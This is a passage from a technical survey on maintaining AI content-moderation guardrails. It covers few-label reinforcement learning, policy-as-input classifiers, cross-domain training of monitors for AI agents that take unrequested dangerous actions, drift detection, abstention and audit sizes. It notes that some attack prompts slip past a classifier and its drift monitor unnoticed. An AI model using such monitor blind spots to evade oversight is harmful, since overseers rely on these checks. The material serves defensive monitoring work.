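If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and six of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 0.6, and each wrong one about −1.7. The model can use these advantages to learn from its own reasoning, although the human label covers only the verdict.

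The tenfold claim comes from tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with 200 to 661 examples often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning with tens of thousands. Reinforcement learning also improved a model already fine-tuned on thousands of examples, but the benefit shrank as the supervised training set grew to tens of thousands.

The hundredfold claim depends on one task and a method of choosing examples. The Meta team ran Qwen3-8B six times on each of 677 examples and selected the 61 on which its verdicts disagreed. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. So few may be enough because the advantage formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all attempts get the same reward, so examples that the model always gets right or wrong contribute little. Finding disagreements takes no labels, so a team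 could select its most useful examples before paying for labels.

This is weak evidence for a hundredfold saving. The supervised comparison used a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test conditions also evidently varied, since Qwen3-8B had an F1 of only 0.61 after reinforcement learning in another experiment on the same task. The reported groups of easy, hard and disputed examples add up to 703 instead of 677. The tenfold saving is more plausible because it appeared across several tasks, but nobody outside Meta can check it because the data are private.

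Even a tenfold saving would matter. Liu and colleagues report that going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold.

The method replaces some of this labour with computation. On one task, the model caught 17% of violations at 90% precision when it wrote 8 attempts per example, and 65% when it wrote 64. The reward also needs careful design. When it depended mainly on the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Rewarding the length and quality of the reasoning countered this and raised F1 on one task from 0.47 to 0.60, although the confidence intervals overlap.

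Reasoning can also make it harder to set a threshold. Once the model has written out its conclusion, the probability of its final answer is usually close to 0 or 1, leaving few intermediate scores. On one task, the share of violations caught at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59% after the team changed the prompt so that the model gave a first decision, answered some narrower questions and then decided again.

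### Content policies as input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open reasoning model that takes the content policy as an input, much as AnySafe's robot filter takes an image of the forbidden outcome. The system message contains the policy, and the user message contains the text to classify. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the instructions specify, such as 0 or 1, or a label with the number of the broken rule.

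OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for the content policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short examples of borderline cases. A forum that allows friendly insults could list them under acceptable content and add an example. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words), although the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several content policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly, so a platform with many rules may have to choose between one less accurate check and several separate ones.

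OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several content policies at once. The larger safeguard model was right on 46.3% of items, the smaller one on 43.6%, and the general-purpose GPT-5 on 43.2%. These figures look low partly because an item counts as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy. With ten policies, for example, a model that judged each correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right on only 48% of items.

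On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both versions had an F1 of 82.9, compared with about 80 for the general models OpenAI built them from. These tests used OpenAI's own content policies or prompts based on them, so they don't show how well the model would apply another company's rules.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) test unseen rules more directly in *DynaGuard*. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 content policies with matching conversations. The rules include "Do not give discounts" and a 60-day limit on returns. Their DynaBench test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules occur in the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

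| Model | DynaBench (unseen rules) | Average of six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard 8B, verdict first | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard 1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

WildGuard was almost as good as DynaGuard on ordinary safety benchmarks but failed on unseen rules, even though Hoover and colleagues supplied custom definitions wherever a guardrail accepted them. The kind of training data accounted for most of the difference. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.3 on DynaBench after training on safety data alone and 75.4 after training on the varied rules. The much smaller UniGuard scored about as well on this benchmark. Models with these scores can still make many errors, since flagging every conversation would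 score 67 if half of them broke a rule.

DynaGuard's error rate varied widely with the kind of rule. It was 1.4% for rules specific to an industry, 53% for rules that required counting, 61% for rules with several clauses and 73% for rules that depended on factual knowledge. The 543 conversations covered 16 kinds of difficulty, so each rate comes from about 34 cases on average.

Policy violations can be subtle. In one DynaBench conversation, a gym's chatbot must not reveal when members train. A user asks for morning appointments if a named member has a session on 15 August, and for afternoon appointments otherwise. The chatbot offers two morning slots, which reveals that the member has a session that day, although neither reply mentions the member's schedule.

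DynaGuard can give its verdict before explaining it, which avoids most of the delay from reasoning and lowered its DynaBench score by only 0.6 points. Cost and delay are a greater concern with gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI writes that it is difficult to run the model on all of a platform's content. Before running its own internal version, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content that needs a closer check, and it sometimes shows users a reply while the check is still running. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of computing power to safety reasoning in recent launches.

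OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model mainly for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. Roblox Guard used both definitions in its prompt and training examples based on the same rules. A more recent guardrail, *AdaGuard* (2026), is meant to identify every rule in a given content policy that an AI agent's behaviour breaks.

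### Training on other classification tasks

A team with few labels can also train on labelled data from a related task. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a yes-or-no question about a text with a single token. One training set had 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled for whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The target task was to decide whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested.

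Training on the cyberattack data alone gave 75% of the improvement that training on labelled agent records gave. The cyberattack data also helped when the team had some agent records, even when cyberattack examples outnumbered them 14 to 1. Data from less closely related tasks generally helped less. Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0.

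However, the training also made the models worse at following new instructions. A model trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical threats and misinformation, although it was prompted to flag only cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They call a second failure "sticking". When they gave the trained model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to the cyberattacks, a mistake it had not made before training. Training on general instructions afterwards largely corrected both problems and only slightly lowered performance on the original task.

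Sticking is a particular risk for a platform that changes its rules while its users keep posting the same kinds of messages. A guardrail fine-tuned on those messages may keep applying the old rules after the platform replaces them in the prompt. A small labelled test should therefore include messages that the old and new rules treat differently, because a guardrail that still applies the old rules can score well on the rest.

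## Detecting a decline and resetting the threshold

A classifier that passes a test on labelled messages can still get worse later, because users start discussing new subjects, harmful messages become more or less common, or the platform changes its rules. Human labels may take weeks to arrive, but the classifier scores every message immediately. An operator can watch those scores for changes and sometimes correct the threshold without new labels.

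### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that works in four steps:

1. Store w scores from a period when the classifier was working normally. Leong used w = 100 and w = 200.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest w scores.
3. For every possible score x, compute the share of scores at or below x in each set, F_old(x) and F_new(x). The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.
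4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a fixed level.

If 95 of 100 old scores are below 0.5 but only 60 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.35.

Two samples of the same traffic always differ a little, and a monitor that checks after every message has many opportunities to find a large gap by chance. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing changed, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

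In the main test, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, most of them harmful. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 runs. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but in 68 it did so before the change. In 45 runs, it raised an alarm on a matching stream that never changed. Seven runs had both problems, which leaves 694 valid detections, or 86.8%. The average delay was about 40 messages with the smaller window and 46 with the larger one.

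| Classifier | Delay, paraphrased harmful prompts | Delay, prompts in Singlish | Delay, known jailbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

The false-alarm rates apply to streams of 500 messages. A forum with 10,000 messages a day produces 20 such streams. If the streams were independent, DeBERTa's monitor would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day, and Text-Moderation's would have a 33% chance. The true rates may be higher, because the unchanged streams shared prompts with the data used to set the alarm level.

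Varied traffic makes false alarms more common. When Leong mixed ordinary harmless prompts with code, fiction and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold on the platform's own traffic, which doesn't need to be labeled.

### What an alarm means

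The changes in the main test were sudden and affected every message, while real changes often affect only some of the traffic. If a share m of messages comes from a new source, then

F_new − F_old = m × (F_source − F_old),

so D can rise by at most m, apart from random variation. With 100 stored scores, the alarm level for DeBERTa in one experiment was 0.292, and the monitor caught a gradual change that reached 30% of messages in only 4 of 10 streams. With 500 stored scores, the alarm level fell to 0.187 and the monitor caught the change in all 10. But if harmful messages went from 1% to 3% of a forum's traffic, D would move by at most 0.02, far below either level.

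CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, is more sensitive to such changes. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change affecting 4% of messages after about 930 messages. However, two runs on varied harmless traffic gave contradictory false-alarm rates of close to 100% and 6.6%, and Leong does not claim that the method is reliable on such traffic.

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but accuracy may be unaffected. One of the five kinds of change in the main test placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 texts the classifier received only harmless material, yet the monitor still raised its alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead describes a monitor that uses disagreement between models to flag changes that harm performance and ignore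 those that don't, although its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change.

Some serious errors barely move the scores. Leong also streamed 22 attack prompts whose harmful requests DeBERTa had scored as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of their scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

Operators should also count replies that contain no verdict, because software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let the prompt through. When Leong limited three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to 16 tokens per reply, none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. With 500 tokens, the same models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

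### Abstaining after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's design switches on a conformal layer, which can abstain and pass a message to a person. It uses labelled examples from before the change:

1. For each example, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the cutoff q that about 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For a new message, compute 1 minus the probability of each label, "safe" and "unsafe", and keep the labels whose value is at most q.
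4. If one label remains, return it. If both or neither remain, abstain.

For about 90% of messages, the correct label should be among those kept; this share is called the coverage. The guarantee holds only while new data resemble the old, as with the thresholds for robot failure detectors.

To adapt the cutoff without new labels, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new messages. It trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell old embeddings from new ones. It uses the output to estimate how common messages like each old example are in the new traffic relative to the old. This estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 10, is the example's weight. The system then sets the cutoff at the weighted 90th percentile. The table gives coverage in per cent for paraphrased harmful prompts.

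| Classifier | Before the change | After, old cutoff | After, reweighted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91 | 40 | 79 |
| Text-Moderation | 88 | 37 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89 | 18 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 92 | 19 | 20 |

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 old examples, so the logistic regression could separate old from new perfectly. It classed every old example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the percentile stayed essentially the same.

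The same problem appeared in a milder form in a control test with Text-Moderation, where nothing had changed. Leong split one set of embeddings at random and trained a logistic regression to tell the two parts apart. It was 94% accurate on its training data but no better than chance on held-out data. A team that trains a classifier to tell source from target messages should therefore always test it on held-out messages.

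Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers first raised coverage on the known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure this gain for the other changes. The gain may also be less useful than it appears. A layer that kept both labels for every message would have perfect coverage without deciding anything, and Leong did not measure how often the layer abstained.

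The test was also poorly suited to reweighting because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. The old examples therefore gave no information about how the classifier scores harmful messages. Reweighting might do better when only the wording or subject of messages changes.

### Judging verdicts with a second model

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, use a second model to estimate whether each of a guardrail's verdicts is correct. They designed the method for companies whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' messages. The second model receives the message and the verdict and estimates

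P(verdict is correct | message, verdict).

It learns from public labelled datasets on which the researchers have already run the guardrail and marked its mistakes. The 13 datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary conversation. Faulkner and colleagues held out each dataset in turn and trained on the other 12. The baseline was to trust every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the held-out datasets.

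| Guardrail | Always trust it | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Fine-tuned Phi-4 | Small network on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 58 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 69 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 70.3 |

All three methods beat the baseline on average, but not on every dataset. GPT-5.4 did better than always trusting the guardrail on 11 of the 13 datasets for Granite Guardian, 10 for gpt-oss-safeguard and only 6 for Qwen3Guard.

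As with Regime-Conditional Verification, judging the verdicts amounts to classifying the messages again, so a model that judges 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts correctly could replace it as a guardrail with 84% accuracy. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at recognising harm than a 2-billion-parameter guardrail. Judging a sample of verdicts can still help an operator who cannot afford to run the larger model on every message.

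The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic. The three guardrails missed 46–59% of harmful inputs on average but flagged only 6–10% of harmless ones, so always trusting their labels works much better when nearly all inputs are harmless. On OpenOrca, a dataset of harmless requests, the second model did not improve on Granite Guardian.

The second model's probabilities are also a poor estimate of overall accuracy. Phi-4's stated confidence differed from the true share of correct verdicts by 21–23 percentage points on average, so a guardrail estimated to be 90% accurate could easily be 70% accurate. The probabilities were better at ranking verdicts, with an AUROC of 73–78%.

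An operator can use that ranking to choose which verdicts to pass to a stronger model. The best rankings kept 24–36% of verdicts at an error rate of at most 10%, and 38–52% at an error rate of at most 15%. Faulkner and colleagues set the cutoffs for keeping a verdict using the test labels, so an operator would need some labelled cases to do the same. They recommend the method for ranking and abstention, not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

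### Correcting for a changed share of harm

If only the share of harmful messages has changed, an operator can correct the threshold in three steps.

First, estimate the new share π_new from the share of messages that the classifier flags, its recall and its false-positive rate, as in the formula for label shift given earlier. Next, adjust each score. If a score p is a true probability, its odds are p / (1 − p), and

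new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Suppose the harmful share of traffic falls from 20% to 1%. The overall odds of harm fall from 0.25 to about 0.0101, a factor of 24.75. A message with a score of 0.9 had odds of 9 and now has odds of about 0.36, or a probability of about 27%. To flag only messages that are at least 90% likely to be harmful, the operator would have to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.9 to about 0.9955.

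This adjustment assumes that the scores are calibrated, which is often untrue. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating the share of toxic comments with classifiers such as Perspective API, warns that a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. The operator may first have to compare the scores with a labelled sample.

Finally, the operator chooses the new threshold. For each candidate, the operator takes recall and the false-positive rate from the old labelled data and calculates precision at the new share of harmful messages. The classifier in the earlier example had a precision of 15% when 1% of messages were harmful. If a stricter threshold lowered its recall from 90% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.2%, precision would rise to 75%, but the classifier would miss four times as many harmful messages.

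In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of such a correction. They tested intent classification rather than moderation. A model had to work out what a virtual assistant's user wanted, and it answered only if an estimate of its reliability was above a threshold. The usual target was for 90% of answers to be correct. The researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents the model knows, from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%.

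With the old threshold, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting, which resampled the calibration data to match the true new share, restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A real operator would not know the true share. The researchers also estimated the weights with a classifier that distinguished old data from new. With those weights, the system answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, below the target. That is roughly 90 wrong answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 30 after exact reweighting.

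A moderation system that abstained as often as the exactly reweighted one would send more than half of its messages to people or a stronger model. Priye and colleagues also tested a moderation classifier, but not under a shift, so how often it would abstain under one is unknown.

### New rules for the same messages

None of these methods can detect a change in the rules if the messages stay the same, for example when a forum decides to start removing friendly insults. D and the estimated harmful share don't change, and a second model trained on the old labels still applies the old rules.

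Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of concept shift by turning a fraction of the model's confident, correct answers into errors. They left the requests unchanged, so reweighting could not help. When 5% of these answers were made wrong, resetting the threshold with new labels brought precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, it found no threshold it could certify and abstained on every request.

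The researchers' own monitor had labels for 5% of the traffic, while Leong's had none. It still caught a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If those 2,000 probes include unlabeled requests, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would have added only two or three errors among the labeled requests.

### How small an audit can be

To catch a change of rules, an audit needs new human labels for a random sample of current messages. Suppose 10% of a classifier's flags used to be wrong. The table gives the approximate number of flagged messages a team must check to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

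| Share of wrong flags rises to | Flagged messages to check |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 950 |
| 15% | 250 |
| 20% | 70 |

About 250 labels are therefore enough to detect a five-point rise, but detecting a shift as small as the one the monitor usually missed takes nearly four times as many. Each label for a robot failure detector is the outcome of a whole attempt, so even the smallest of these audits requires watching 70 attempts.

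Proving that a classifier still meets a target can take many more labels than detecting a large decline. Priye and colleagues calculate how many decisions a team must label to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% are correct. If the true rate is 95%, a sample of 179 gives an 80% chance of passing, and the classifier passes if no more than 11 of those decisions are wrong. A platform that wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 rules needs 450 labels per rule, or 13,407 per rule if the true rate is only 91%.

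Checking flagged messages reveals when the rules have become more lenient. If the rules have become stricter, the errors are among the messages the classifier let through, few of which are harmful. Suppose the harmful share of those messages doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. A random sample of 250 would then contain one harmful message on average, and detecting the change reliably would take about 4,000 labels.

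A second model can reduce this work by selecting which messages to label. If half of the missed harmful messages are in the 5% that it scores as most suspicious, labeling 250 messages from that group would find about ten of them instead of one. Even then, a single audit has only about an even chance of detecting the doubling. The team also has to sample some of the remaining messages, because a second model that follows the old rules will miss some of the same harm. To estimate the total, the team weights each label by the inverse of that message's chance of selection.

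Zhang and colleagues use a second model's labels in another way, to make a small random audit more precise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that monitors without labels can bound their false alarms only under assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. In its simplest form, their estimate is

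error rate = second model's estimate on unlabelled messages + (true error rate in the audit − second model's estimate in the audit).

Suppose a second model estimates the classifier's error rate at 8% on 10,000 unlabelled messages and 7% on 300 audited ones, but human labels show that the rate on those 300 was 10%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, as long as the audited messages are a random sample of the same traffic. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, and the method can give less weight to a poor one.

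The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The operator can check the monitor after every batch without exceeding the chosen chance of a false alarm. However, the average responds slowly to a sudden rise in errors. After nine weeks at 5% and one at 15%, the average is only 6%. An operator who knows when the rules changed should restart the average from that day.
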